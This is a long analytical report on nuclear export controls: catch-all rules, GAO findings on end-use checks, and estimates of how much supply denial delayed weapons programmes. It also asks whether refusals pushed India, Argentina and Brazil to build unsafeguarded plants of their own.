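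If the government knows something that the company does not, perhaps from intelligence, it can inform the company that the sale needs a licence. The company must then hold the goods, even if it sees nothing wrong with the buyer. Commerce consults other departments, then approves the export, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Shipping without the licence is an offence. But if neither the company nor the government suspects anything, the company can export the machine without a licence.

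President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, and the rules that followed in 1991 extended this approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. The principle survives in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American goods that are on no list remain subject to controls on their end use and end user (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

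The European Union included a catch-all in its first regulation on dual-use exports, in 1994. Under the current regulation, from 2021, an exporter needs authorisation for unlisted goods if its national authority has told it that the goods "are or may be intended" for use in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who is "aware" of such a purpose must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also extend the duty to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion, so companies in different countries can face different obligations over the same order.

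The Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all clause is binding only through members' national laws. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, legally binds every UN member. It followed the exposure of the Khan network, whose middlemen had shown that buyers could defeat list-based controls by ordering parts through third countries. The resolution requires states to maintain "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls", along with controls on end users and penalties for violations.

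Resolution 1540 does not expressly require a catch-all control. It applies to materials covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists, and each government decides what is "appropriate". A state can pass a law that satisfies the resolution's wording and still have few officials able to recognise a suspicious order.

### Checking the buyer

A licensing officer usually starts with an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states what the goods are for and often promises not to pass them on. For sensitive sales, the buyer's government may also give an assurance. GAO's *Controlling Exports of Dual-Use Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983) examined whether the United States could verify such promises. In 1994, GAO found that the United States still did not systematically verify governments' assurances, because officials regarded them as diplomatic commitments.

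Officials can also carry out end-use checks. Before a licence is approved, embassy staff may visit the buyer to see whether it exists and has a believable need for the goods. After delivery, a post-shipment check should confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as the licence allows. GAO counted these checks in two audits, which cover different sets of licences.

| | Fiscal years 1991–92 | Fiscal years 2000–02 |
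|---|---|---|
| Licences examined | 8,370 nuclear-related dual-use cases referred to the Energy Department | 7,680 dual-use licences of all kinds approved for countries of concern |
| Pre-licence checks | 221 (2.6%) | Outside the audit |
| Post-shipment checks | 56 | 428 (about 6%) |
| Results | 21 applications with unfavourable pre-licence checks, 7 of them later approved | 82% of post-shipment checks favourable |

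These percentages are shares of licences, so they overstate how much trade the checks reach. Most unlisted goods leave the country without a licence, so officials have no application to select for a check. Commerce checked some goods after shipment that had not needed a licence, but it mainly checked goods it already controlled.

Officials also did not always choose the most useful cases to check. In the eight countries of concern, about 63% of the nuclear-related pre-licence checks in 1991 and 1992 involved items that weapons-laboratory experts considered less worrying, mostly computers. About 39% involved buyers whom the Energy Department had already identified as a nuclear concern, so a visit to establish who they were added little. In fiscal year 1991, Israel received 15 licences for fibrous material, which can be used in centrifuges, and the Commerce Department made no pre-licence check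 on any of them.

A visit could also mislead. In May 1989 American embassy staff toured Badr, an Iraqi state factory that wanted to import a machine tool, and reported that it was a reliable recipient of US technology. UN inspectors later found that Badr was a primary contributor to the nuclear weapons programme. The website exportcontrols.info lists it among the plants that made parts for electromagnetic separation. Commerce eventually returned the application without action, so this error did not give Iraq the tool. The embassy staff whom GAO interviewed said that they had no training in how a buyer might divert nuclear dual-use goods, and Commerce often failed to tell them why it had asked for a visit.

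Many of the weaknesses remained ten years later. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), officials made 104 of the 428 post-shipment checks at the importer's premises even though another company was using the goods. They rated 62 checks favourable without seeing the item. Only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of their licence conditions. Of Commerce's 35 active agents who had made such checks, 26 answered GAO's survey. Most of those 26 had received training on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but over three-quarters had none in electronics, lasers or several other technologies that together accounted for 89% of the checks.

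### Consent, intelligence and interdiction

American agents have police powers at home but cannot conduct investigations while making checks abroad. They need the company's cooperation and often the host government's, and the buyers that most need a visit may belong to that government. At the time of the 2004 audit, China limited the number of checks each year and required Commerce to follow set procedures. India had refused access to some sites until 2003, when it opened all the sites Commerce requested in May of that year. Russia and Hong Kong did not require advance notice, although some Russian government bodies wanted clearance first.

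When a suspect shipment has already left, governments can try interdiction, which means stopping it in port or in transit. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, participating states pledge to do this within existing law. On the high seas, they generally need the consent of the ship's flag state. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to an Italian port, where inspectors found centrifuge parts from the Khan network. Interdiction can work even when the exporter has lied and the licensing office is unaware of the shipment, but only if someone knows which ship to stop.

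It is hard to measure how often these measures stop nuclear goods. The 1991–92 figures give a rough upper limit for pre-licence checks. At most 14 applications failed after an unfavourable check, and GAO does not show that the check was the reason in each case. Commerce officials told GAO in 2004 that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check. However, their database did not record what had started an investigation, so they could not trace the effect of checks systematically. In a separate review of missile-related exports, GAO found too few post-shipment checks to determine how far buyers were complying.

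Officials do not always act on an unfavourable result either. Between 2000 and 2002, Commerce put 53 companies on its internal watch list after 81 unfavourable post-shipment checks worldwide, but those companies could still obtain licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (1994) found that the screening lists omitted some parties that pre-licence checks or intelligence reports had already flagged.

The Commerce Department objected that the 2004 audit expected too much of post-shipment checks and undervalued their use in later licensing decisions. But in its own guidance, the department called these checks the first line of defence once goods had left the country. Deterrence is a better argument for the controls, though the figures cannot measure it. Energy Department officials told GAO that illegitimate buyers rarely apply for the most critical nuclear items because they expect a refusal. Deterring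 these buyers may keep an American part out of a weapons programme, or it may send them to a supplier that checks its customers less closely.

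## How many years did nuclear supply controls add to weapons programmes?

The delay caused by supply controls is the difference between how long a weapons programme took and how long it would have taken without them. Historians can establish the first figure, at least roughly, but the second is counterfactual and has to be estimated. The number of blocked sales is a poor guide to the delay, because a buyer refused by one supplier may find another supplier or another method.

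Pakistan took about 18 years to get from its decision to a first weapon. We can't tell how many of those years supply controls added without knowing when Pakistan would have finished if France had delivered the reprocessing plant it had sold and European firms had kept selling inverters to anyone who asked. Pakistan might have finished five years sooner, or its engineers might have spent those years on problems that imports could not solve. A refusal to supply equipment can also block one route to a weapon without slowing the whole programme. When suppliers withheld equipment for lasers, Iraq moved staff from its laser project to electromagnetic separation.

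### The slowdown after 1970

The best-known comparison of programme lengths is in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. He lists 17 states that made a dedicated effort to build a nuclear explosive, leaving out those that only explored the idea. He measures each project from the government's decision to pursue the bomb until it tests one successfully, deploys untested weapons or gives up. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years.

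| Projects launched | Years from decision to success | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | 7.6 |
| From 1970 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | 17.3 |

The figures are right, but the second average is based on three countries that have little in common. Without North Korea it falls to 11.5 years, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from about ten years to four. The dates also involve judgement. Hymans counts North Korea's project as running until 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure. He concedes that the data are "hardly unimpeachable", though he adds that other lists of weapons projects show the same trends.

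The averages also leave out every project that failed. Libya's project lasted 33 years and Yugoslavia's 13, and Iran's had run for about 25 years without producing a weapon when Hymans wrote. If controls led some countries to abandon slow projects, comparing only the successful projects misses what may have been the controls' largest effect.

Hymans attributes the slowdown to how the projects were managed. A weapons project needs many scientists and technicians to work carefully for years, and he argues that leaders get this only if they respect their staff's professional standards. Where state institutions are weak, leaders tend to interfere and slow their own projects.

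He finds the usual technical explanations inadequate. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they decided to seek a weapon, which should have made them faster. The choice between plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) doesn't explain the pattern either. Of the nine successful states other than the United States, six first succeeded with plutonium and three with HEU, and the HEU group includes both Pakistan, which was slow, and South Africa, which was quick.

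### Why controls cannot account for the whole difference

The dates make it hard to attribute a ten-year delay to supply controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list in 1992, but by Hymans's count Pakistan had completed its weapons project by 1990. Before then, suppliers had restricted sales to Pakistan only piecemeal. South Africa decided to build a weapon in 1974, the year of India's test, and took five years. Yugoslavia started its programme the same year and gave up in the late 1980s.

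The two groups also differ in wealth and industry. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had large industrial economies when they began their programmes, while Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer. North Korea has also faced trade sanctions that go well beyond nuclear goods.

Attacks delayed some programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2010. The time these programmes took therefore includes delays that supply controls did not cause.

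Selection is the least obvious problem. According to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020), 24 of 58 economically capable states had engaged in nuclear weapons activities before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and 13 of 83 did so afterwards. The states that decided not to try after 1968 may have been the ones that would have built a weapon soonest.

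Suppose four states would need 5, 7, 15 and 21 years to complete a weapons programme, an average of 12. If a threat of sanctions persuades the first two not to start, the average for the other two is 18, six years higher, even though no programme has slowed down.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that American sanctions worked largely as a threat. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, and governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection mostly did not seek nuclear weapons. The sanctions actually imposed after that fell on more isolated governments with less to lose, which is why they have a poor record. Civil nuclear trade adds to the pressure, because a country caught trying to build a bomb may lose the foreign supplies its power reactors need. A threat to withhold supplies can therefore prevent a programme altogether, and a study of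 delay would not count that case.

### Does foreign help speed programmes up?

If help from abroad makes a weapon more likely, withholding help should make it less likely. In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) tested whether such help does make a weapon more likely, using data on 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. He counted only "sensitive nuclear assistance", which means helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He excluded scientific exchanges, uranium mining and ordinary reactors. He found twelve recipients.

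Kroenig estimated how sensitive assistance affects the hazard, which is the chance that a state without a nuclear weapon acquires one in a given year. Assistance raised the hazard by 711%, or roughly eightfold, after he controlled for income, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors. Among the 18 states that had a weapons programme, it raised the hazard by 338%, a little over fourfold. The second comparison is more relevant to delay because it leaves out states that never wanted a weapon.

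That fourfold figure translates directly into years only if the yearly chance of success stays the same throughout a programme. In that case, a programme needing five years with help would need about twenty without it. But a state in its first year of work is further from a bomb than one in its tenth, and Kroenig's method, a Cox regression, estimates the ratio between hazards without estimating how the underlying hazard changes over time.

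The result also depends on very few successes. Nine states acquired weapons in the period Kroenig studied, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. He removed each of the three in turn and got similar results. He also matched recipients with similar states that had received no help, which made the estimated effect larger. But matching can't correct for unmeasured factors, such as how badly a government wanted the bomb. Suppliers may have helped the most determined buyers, who would have been more likely than average to succeed anyway.

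Kroenig's cases show how help might save time. Israel had a small research reactor in 1958. France then built a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design and trained Israeli scientists. Kroenig dates the first Israeli weapon to 1967, which would make the programme nine years long, while Hymans counts 15. China provided Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

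Nine of the twelve recipients of nuclear help on Kroenig's list had no weapon by 2000. One of them was Egypt, which he lists as receiving French reprocessing help in 1980, yet he also writes that it failed to build a weapon because suppliers kept turning it down.

Alexander Montgomery had already argued in 2005 that states which receive equipment and designs will still struggle without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by running a weapons programme. Libya fits his account well. By Kroenig's count, it received enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and a weapon design from Pakistan, but gave up without building a bomb. Hardware saves little time for a state that cannot use it, so a refusal to sell hardware may delay such a state less than it seems.

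Matthew Fuhrmann studied a much wider range of help, including ordinary civilian cooperation, in 2,470 cases. He concluded that all types of civilian assistance raise the risk of proliferation, and he expected the effect to depend on the threats a state faces. Training and reactor experience lower the cost of a later weapons programme, which matters more to a government that has come to fear an attack.

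Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical projects that the IAEA runs in its member states, using data from 1972 to 2000. They separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration and research reactors, from those on medicine or farming. An increase in fuel-cycle projects from the average of 0.7 to 4.1 was associated with a rise in the yearly probability of having a weapons programme from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, a similar increase was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in that probability.

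Brown and Kaplow allow for causation in either direction. Cheap technical help may tempt a government to start a weapons programme, or a government that already has one may ask for more fuel-cycle projects. Once they included IAEA projects in their analysis, neither sensitive nor civilian help from other states had a statistically significant effect on whether a state pursued weapons. This suggests that Kroenig's large percentages depend on the period and on the other variables in the analysis. It doesn't refute his findings, because he covered a longer period and studied which states acquired a weapon, not which were pursuing one.

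Whether buyers can get help also depends on the market. Eliza Gheorghe argued in 2019 that a buyer can play competing suppliers off against each other, and that the great powers restrain this trade best when they are not intense rivals. Kroenig's list shows that in the years when suppliers were first agreeing on common rules, France helped Taiwan with reprocessing in 1975, Italy helped Iraq in 1976, and West Germany helped Brazil with both reprocessing and enrichment in 1979. A written rule with that many exceptions would probably have added less time to weapons programmes than the same rule did after 1992.

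*Tracking the technology*, in Nuclear Engineering International, cites unnamed analysts who estimate that German scientists sped up the Soviet weapons effort by perhaps five to ten years. This estimate deserves little weight, because the whole effort took only four years by Hymans's count. The first Soviet bomb also used plutonium, so the German work on centrifuges can't have contributed much to it.

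### Can a state build centrifuges without suppliers?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, argues that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. Because plants using these centrifuges are also very hard to detect, he thinks governments should worry less about technology and more about why states want weapons.

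Kemp's project covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He found that technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing tools came to exceed what a centrifuge requires. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which he thinks many or most developing countries could now match. If he is right, controls on basic centrifuges may have delayed the early programmes by years, but they would delay a new one very little.

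American officials had long feared this. A 1960 report in the Wilson Center's digital archive warned that the centrifuge could allow as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries to produce uranium-235 for weapons. A study by the Union Carbide Nuclear Company concluded that even a country with as little industry as Cuba could have the technology within eight years with a larger nation's help. That condition weakens the study as support for Kemp, since controls are meant to prevent foreign help.

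The main objection to Kemp's argument comes from the programmes that worried other governments most. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea each lacked the ability to make centrifuges on its own. They concentrated on buying abroad. Kemp's list of countries that developed the technology independently includes Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry to draw on.

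This evidence is inconclusive, because a state that can import parts will usually do so even if it could eventually make them. Stewart dates Khan's transfer of the Urenco designs to 1974 and Pakistan's first working centrifuges to 1978. The imports and stolen designs presumably saved time, but nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without them.

Iraq's centrifuge effort floundered until German engineers arrived, which is some evidence against the idea that almost anyone can build a centrifuge unaided. Kemp responds that a state must also know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions, and possibly Iraq's, held it back. He accepts that controls make such weaknesses worse.

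Kemp and Hymans both think the machinery has become easier to make and that some governments will still fail to make it, so they agree more than the titles of their works suggest. They disagree about how common such failures are, and therefore about how much protection other countries can expect from them. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* praised Kemp's article but doubted that it would end a dispute that has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

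### Where controls probably cost the most time

Controls probably caused the most delay on the plutonium route, at least where a state wanted to buy a complete reprocessing plant. Few suppliers could sell one, and the sale was too large to hide. France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the plant, and Pakistan did not get its first weapon by that route. The cancellation may have delayed Pakistan's weapons programme much less than it delayed the plutonium project, because the centrifuge work was already under way. Stewart notes that American diplomats, following President Carter's priorities, kept concentrating on reprocessing while Pakistan was trying to buy centrifuge parts.

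Supply controls came too late to prevent Pakistan's first centrifuges. Pakistan's buyers had been working in Europe for more than a year by the time Britain moved to control inverters in late 1978. Later restrictions may still have slowed the programme by making the centrifuge plant harder to expand and maintain, though such a delay would be hard to date from the record.

Kemp grants that better centrifuges are easier to control. They need stronger materials and more exact manufacturing, and denying them to a state can delay its programme considerably. A first bomb takes 5,400 separative work units (SWU). To do that work in a year, a state needs roughly 6,700 machines of 0.8 SWU each, but only about 900 of 6 SWU each. A government limited to the basic type has to build, balance and maintain several times as many machines, or wait longer. Kemp also thinks controls still work against methods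 other than the centrifuge.

Controls seem to have slowed programmes most where a government depended on imports and had trouble organising its own research. Consistent with this, Kroenig found that states that made their own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of electrical capacity had a hazard of acquiring weapons about thirty times that of states below this level. Foreign help made a much smaller difference. An industrial state can replace a refused part, and a state with very little industry may fail whether or not anyone sells to it, so the states in between are the most likely to lose years to a refusal. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* reaches a similar conclusion about proliferation risk, which it finds highest in states with a medium level of nuclear development, because less advanced states probably cannot build a weapon and more advanced ones have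 already passed up the chance.

Neither Hymans nor Kroenig estimates how long controls delayed any single country, so the ranges below are only limits derived from Hymans's dates. The upper limit is a programme's length minus the pre-1970 average of 7.6 years. It probably overstates the effect of controls, because it attributes all the extra time to them and assumes that Pakistan and North Korea would otherwise have worked as fast as a group that included the United States and the Soviet Union. The lower limit is zero, because the other causes could account for all the extra time.

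| Case | Length and outcome | Delay from supply controls | Source and reasoning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 5 years, weapon | No sign of any | Hymans; faster than the pre-1970 average | Moderate |
| Pakistan | 18 years, weapon | 0 to 10 years | Hymans for the dates; Stewart on late controls, which suggests the lower half of the range | Low |
| North Korea | 29 years, weapon | 0 to 21 years | Hymans for the dates; poverty, sanctions and management are mixed in | Very low |
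| Iraq | 9 years, abandoned | Some on lasers, unknown overall | FAS on the laser project; war ended the programme | Low |
| Libya | 33 years, abandoned | Some, no figure | MIT News; Kemp blames Libya's institutions first | Moderate that there was a delay, very low on its size |
| Iran | About 25 years without a weapon when Hymans wrote | Unknown | Hymans for the length; sabotage and political choices are mixed in | Very low |
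| Soviet Union | 4 years, weapon | None; German help may have saved 5 to 10 years | Nuclear Engineering International, citing unnamed analysts | Very low |

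## Did export denial push India, Argentina and Brazil to build their own plants?

Supply controls delayed nuclear programs, but they may also have led some governments to build the plants they could not buy. Inspectors had no right to enter a plant that a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had built for itself. Critics of export denial argue that trade would have kept such plants under safeguards, and critics of the American chip controls now make the same argument about China. The usual nuclear examples are India, Argentina and Brazil. In the 1970s all three were outside the treaty and lost supplies they had counted on, and all later ran plants that no inspector visited.

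The charge holds only if the refusal changed the government's plans and the government would have been willing to do without the plant had imports continued. Dates give a partial test, since the charge is stronger if the plant first appears in official plans after the refusal. Plans made years earlier count against it, although a refusal can lead a government to fund a plant it had long wanted. Officials' explanations need checking against those dates, because officials can make an unsafeguarded plant sound like self-defence by blaming a foreign supplier.

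### India chose self-reliance before 1974

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's atomic programme, wanted it to run on Indian resources. India has little uranium but a lot of thorium, which reactors can turn into fuel, so his 1950s plan moved in stages from natural-uranium reactors to thorium. The plan depended on reprocessing, because plutonium from the early reactors would fuel the next ones. India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964 and began building its own power reactor near Madras, based on a Canadian design, in 1971. It did both before its 1974 nuclear test and the refusals that followed. A paper by the Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the programme, also presents self-reliance as a strategy India adopted to use its own resources.

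The refusals still hurt India's nuclear program. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976, leaving a second Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it, and it entered commercial service in 1981. Each reactor of this type needs a few hundred tonnes of heavy water, and India's heavy-water plants started production late. The Soviet Union sold India some heavy water under safeguards, but the shortage also gave India a reason to deal with middlemen such as the West German exporter who shipped Soviet heavy water under false declarations.

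The longest dispute concerned fuel for Tarapur, a pair of American-built reactors north of Bombay that ran on imported low-enriched uranium. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply that fuel for thirty years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978, made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. After a transition of up to two years, the condition also applied to agreements already in force.

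India rejected the condition and accused the United States of breaking a contract. Carter approved a further shipment in 1980, and the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Tarapur stayed under safeguards, and India did not build a commercial enrichment plant to supply it.

By 1984 the Department of Atomic Energy thought it had overcome the embargo. The first Madras reactor had entered commercial service, and heavy-water plants at Tuticorin and Kota had started production. According to Frontline's *Thwarted nuclear ambitions*, officials believed Indian research and industry could now support a large programme, and they set a target of 10,000 megawatts of electrical capacity (MWe) by 2000. India missed that target and the ones that followed.

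| Target set | Goal | Capacity India had |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 10,000 MWe by 2000 | About 2,700 MWe at the end of 2000 |
| About 2004 | 20,000 MWe by 2020 | 8,180 MWe in early 2024 |
| 2011 | 14,600 MWe by 2020–21 | 8,180 MWe in early 2024 |

The later targets come from World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, and the 2024 capacity from CAPS (2024), an Indian defence think tank.

Isolation explains part of the shortfall. Until the mid-1990s India's reactors had some of the lowest capacity factors in the world, meaning they produced much less electricity than they could have. Transcend's *Nuclear Power in India* attributes this to the technical difficulty of working alone. The average capacity factor rose from 60% in 1995 to 85% in 2001–02, while most suppliers were still refusing to sell, so Indian engineers evidently learned to manage without them. It fell between 2008 and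 2010 because uranium ran short after years in which India could import very little.

Money was also short. For the five-year plan covering 1992 to 1997, the department proposed to spend about 151 billion rupees, but the government approved 43 billion. Less than 8 billion of that was to come from the government's budget.

The 2008 waiver ended most of the refusals, so it allows a rough check on how much denial mattered. According to The India Forum (2019), Prime Minister Manmohan Singh suggested in 2007 that the 2020 target could double to 40,000 MWe if international cooperation resumed. Four years later the government cut the target to 14,600 MWe. India's liability law discouraged foreign reactor companies, but it does not explain the delays to reactors of Indian design. Construction of two of these, at Kakrapar, began in November 2010 on a five-year schedule. The first started its chain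 reaction after almost ten years and the second after thirteen. In July 2026 the department told parliament how India would reach 100,000 MWe by 2047, according to World Nuclear Association's *India*.

Indian officials have tended to use the embargo both to explain self-reliance and to excuse slow progress. The physicist M. V. Ramana argues, in an account The India Forum repeats, that the atomic establishment announces targets it cannot meet in order to stay relevant to politicians. George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) also attributes much of the programme's momentum to the ambitions of Indian scientists and political leaders. Firstpost's *India is waking up from nuclear energy dream* compares the atomic department with India's space agency, which built world-class launchers despite facing embargoes too, although it also received more money than the atomic department in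 the 1990s.

India is therefore weak evidence that export denial leads countries to build their own plants. It had already decided to build reactors and reprocess fuel, and the refusals mostly made that work slower and more expensive. They may also have reduced inspection. If Canada had stayed, it could have asked for safeguards on any further reactors it supplied, whereas India built the Madras reactors and their successors outside safeguards. But the Madras project was already under way when Canada left, and it is unclear how many Canadian reactors India would have wanted.

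### Argentina's enrichment plant

Most of Argentina's plans were also old. Its National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) chose reactors that burn natural uranium because, as a later head of the commission put it, people thought enrichment was "beyond the reach of countries like ours". These reactors need heavy water. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history based on Argentine and Brazilian archives, traces Argentine laboratory work on heavy water to the early 1950s. Technicians chemically separated plutonium from spent fuel in 1969. A plan for 1975 to 1985 called for a complete domestic fuel cycle and five power reactors. In May 1976, the commission announced two heavy-water plants to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Argentina to refine uranium*.

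Suppliers then tightened their terms. Canada was building Argentina's second power reactor, at Embalse, and in December 1976 it began to require full-scope safeguards before it would carry out contracts it had already signed. It then banned the sale of heavy water for the reactor. In November 1977 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, visited Buenos Aires to urge Argentina to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The commission's president, Carlos Castro Madero, offered to do so in exchange for heavy water. The American embassy had warned a month earlier that ratification would be politically damaging, partly because Argentines would see it as giving in to foreign pressure.

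The 1978 Act also ended American supplies of enriched uranium for Argentina's small research reactors. Dunlap found that Argentine officials began planning a secret enrichment plant less than six months after Carter signed the Act. They gave the work to INVAP, a state-owned technology company founded in 1976. INVAP chose gaseous diffusion and had to develop its own porous barriers. It tested them in a small pilot plant at Bariloche, then started on a larger plant at Pilcaniyeu, about 60 km away.

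Of the plants in the three countries, Pilcaniyeu best fits the claim that export denial pushed countries to build their own. Argentina decided to build it soon after the refusal, and the commission had earlier designed its reactor programme to avoid enrichment. Castro Madero revealed the project on 18 November 1983, three weeks before an elected government replaced the military one, and gave the fuel cut-off as the reason.

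American intelligence analysts thought he had other reasons too. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) noted that Argentina had long wanted a full fuel cycle outside safeguards. The analysts believed the announcement was timed partly to persuade the incoming government to keep funding nuclear research. The CIA's *Argentina* (1985) judged that the programme owed more to a need for prestige than for energy independence or weapons.

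The size of the plant also suggests wider aims. Castro Madero said it would produce 500 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year, which contains 100 kg of uranium-235. A 10-megawatt research reactor, the size of Argentina's largest, burns less than 5 kg of that a year. The rest could have served power reactors or exports. In 1977 Argentina had agreed to build Peru a research reactor that needed enriched fuel, and Dunlap thinks exporting such reactors was perhaps the most important motive. But by 1985 the Soviet Union had supplied the uranium for the Peruvian reactor, and the commission planned to use Soviet fuel in one of its own. So Argentina could get research-reactor fuel elsewhere, although its officials couldn't have been sure of that in 1978.

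The CIA estimated the plant's planned capacity at 15,000 to 20,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. A first bomb takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, so this was enough in theory for about three bombs a year. But the plant could not produce weapons-grade uranium in a single pass. To reach that level, Argentina would have had to add about 700 stages to the planned 1,840, or feed partly enriched uranium through the plant again.

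President Reynaldo Bignone, in a letter giving Brazil advance notice, said that Argentina had developed the technology "without any external assistance". According to the CIA, however, INVAP had used dummy firms to buy equipment and materials for the pilot plant from several West European companies. By this account, the export controls of the time did not stop a buyer that hid its identity.

Argentina's experience gives the critics of denial some support, because trade brought inspectors into the plants that foreigners supplied. In 1985 a heavy-water plant that a Swiss company was building was due to come under safeguards, while Argentina's home-built heavy-water pilot plant was not. In Córdoba, a plant supplied by West Germany to make uranium dioxide, the material in reactor fuel, was under safeguards, but a smaller Argentine-built one was not. Argentina was also building a third uranium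 dioxide plant there, which it considered free of safeguards because the technology was its own. Trade did not stop Argentina from starting this third plant, although by the CIA's account the first two together already made more than enough uranium dioxide for the country's two working power reactors.

Denial is a poor explanation for how slowly the programme then moved.

| Project | Planned completion | What happened |
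|---|---|---|
| Five power reactors | 1985 | Two were running in 1985 |
| Reprocessing plant at Ezeiza | 1982 | In 1985 the CIA expected late 1988 at the earliest |
| Heavy-water plant at Arroyito | 1984 | In 1985 the CIA expected 1987 or 1988 |
| Enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu | 1985 | In 1985 the CIA expected full operation in 1987 or 1988 |
| Atucha II power reactor | 1990, as of 1985 | Construction was effectively complete in 2011 |

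The date for Atucha II is from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*. The Swiss company stopped work at Arroyito because Argentina had not paid it, and the Embalse reactor stood idle for months because the country could not afford repairs. The CIA did expect technical problems at Pilcaniyeu, such as leaking welds and clogged barriers, and foreign help might have shortened the time needed to fix them.

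### Brazil's deal with West Germany and the navy's programme

Brazil first turned towards another supplier because of a shortage, four years before the 1978 Act. The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974 because its plants were fully booked. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to provide Brazil with four to eight power reactors and the technology for the whole fuel cycle, which Dunlap describes as the largest technology transfer in history at that point. He quotes the policy analyst Sharon Squassoni, who says that Brazil signed soon after learning that the United States would not supply it with low-enriched uranium.

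The Carter administration pressed both governments in 1977 to drop the enrichment and reprocessing parts of the deal. They refused, but Brazil still did not get the enrichment technology it wanted. West Germany developed centrifuges through Urenco, and its Dutch partners objected to exporting them to Brazil. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle process, which blows a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and a light gas at high speed around a tight curve. The heavier molecules move towards the outer wall, and a thin blade splits the stream. Nobody had used the method on a commercial scale, and it used a great deal of electricity.

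From the late 1970s the Brazilian navy ran its own secret programme, outside safeguards, alongside the German one. The navy developed uranium conversion and enrichment as part of a plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). It chose centrifuges to enrich the uranium. In September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment.

Brazilian officials explained this parallel programme as an answer to foreign obstruction, and the historical record partly supports them. According to Patti's *Brazil in the Global Nuclear Order, 1945-2018* (2021), Brazil tried from the start of the nuclear age to master the fuel cycle through cooperation but repeatedly met international limits. In the early 1950s Admiral Álvaro Alberto ordered centrifuges in West Germany, and the occupying powers held up the shipment. Brazil had therefore sought enrichment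 technology and met obstruction about 25 years before the 1978 Act. A review in Connections credits Patti with combining domestic, regional and global causes that earlier writers had treated separately.

*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) gives the 1978 Act a more direct role. It draws on government documents and a 2012 conference of former Argentine and Brazilian officials. Its introduction concludes that the two countries responded to the Act separately, each expanding its own enrichment work even though this meant doing some of it in secret. The evidence suggests that Brazil, at least, was already working on enrichment before the Act.

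Brazil's navy would probably have built its own plant even if West Germany had sold Brazil centrifuges that worked. The navy wanted to fuel a submarine reactor without foreign conditions, and German technology came with safeguards and a promise of peaceful use. Working German centrifuges would still have given Brazil less civilian reason to develop its own. The available evidence isn't enough to be sure, because Brazil still keeps documents on parts of the parallel programme secret.

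### How denial slowed the work and helped its backers

Export denial can delay a nuclear programme and still strengthen its supporters. When a supplier withdraws, engineers lose time, as they did in Rajasthan, but their agency gains an argument for a larger budget and fewer foreign conditions. Completion dates alone will show the delay but not this political effect. Officials' memoirs may emphasise the political effect and understate the delay.

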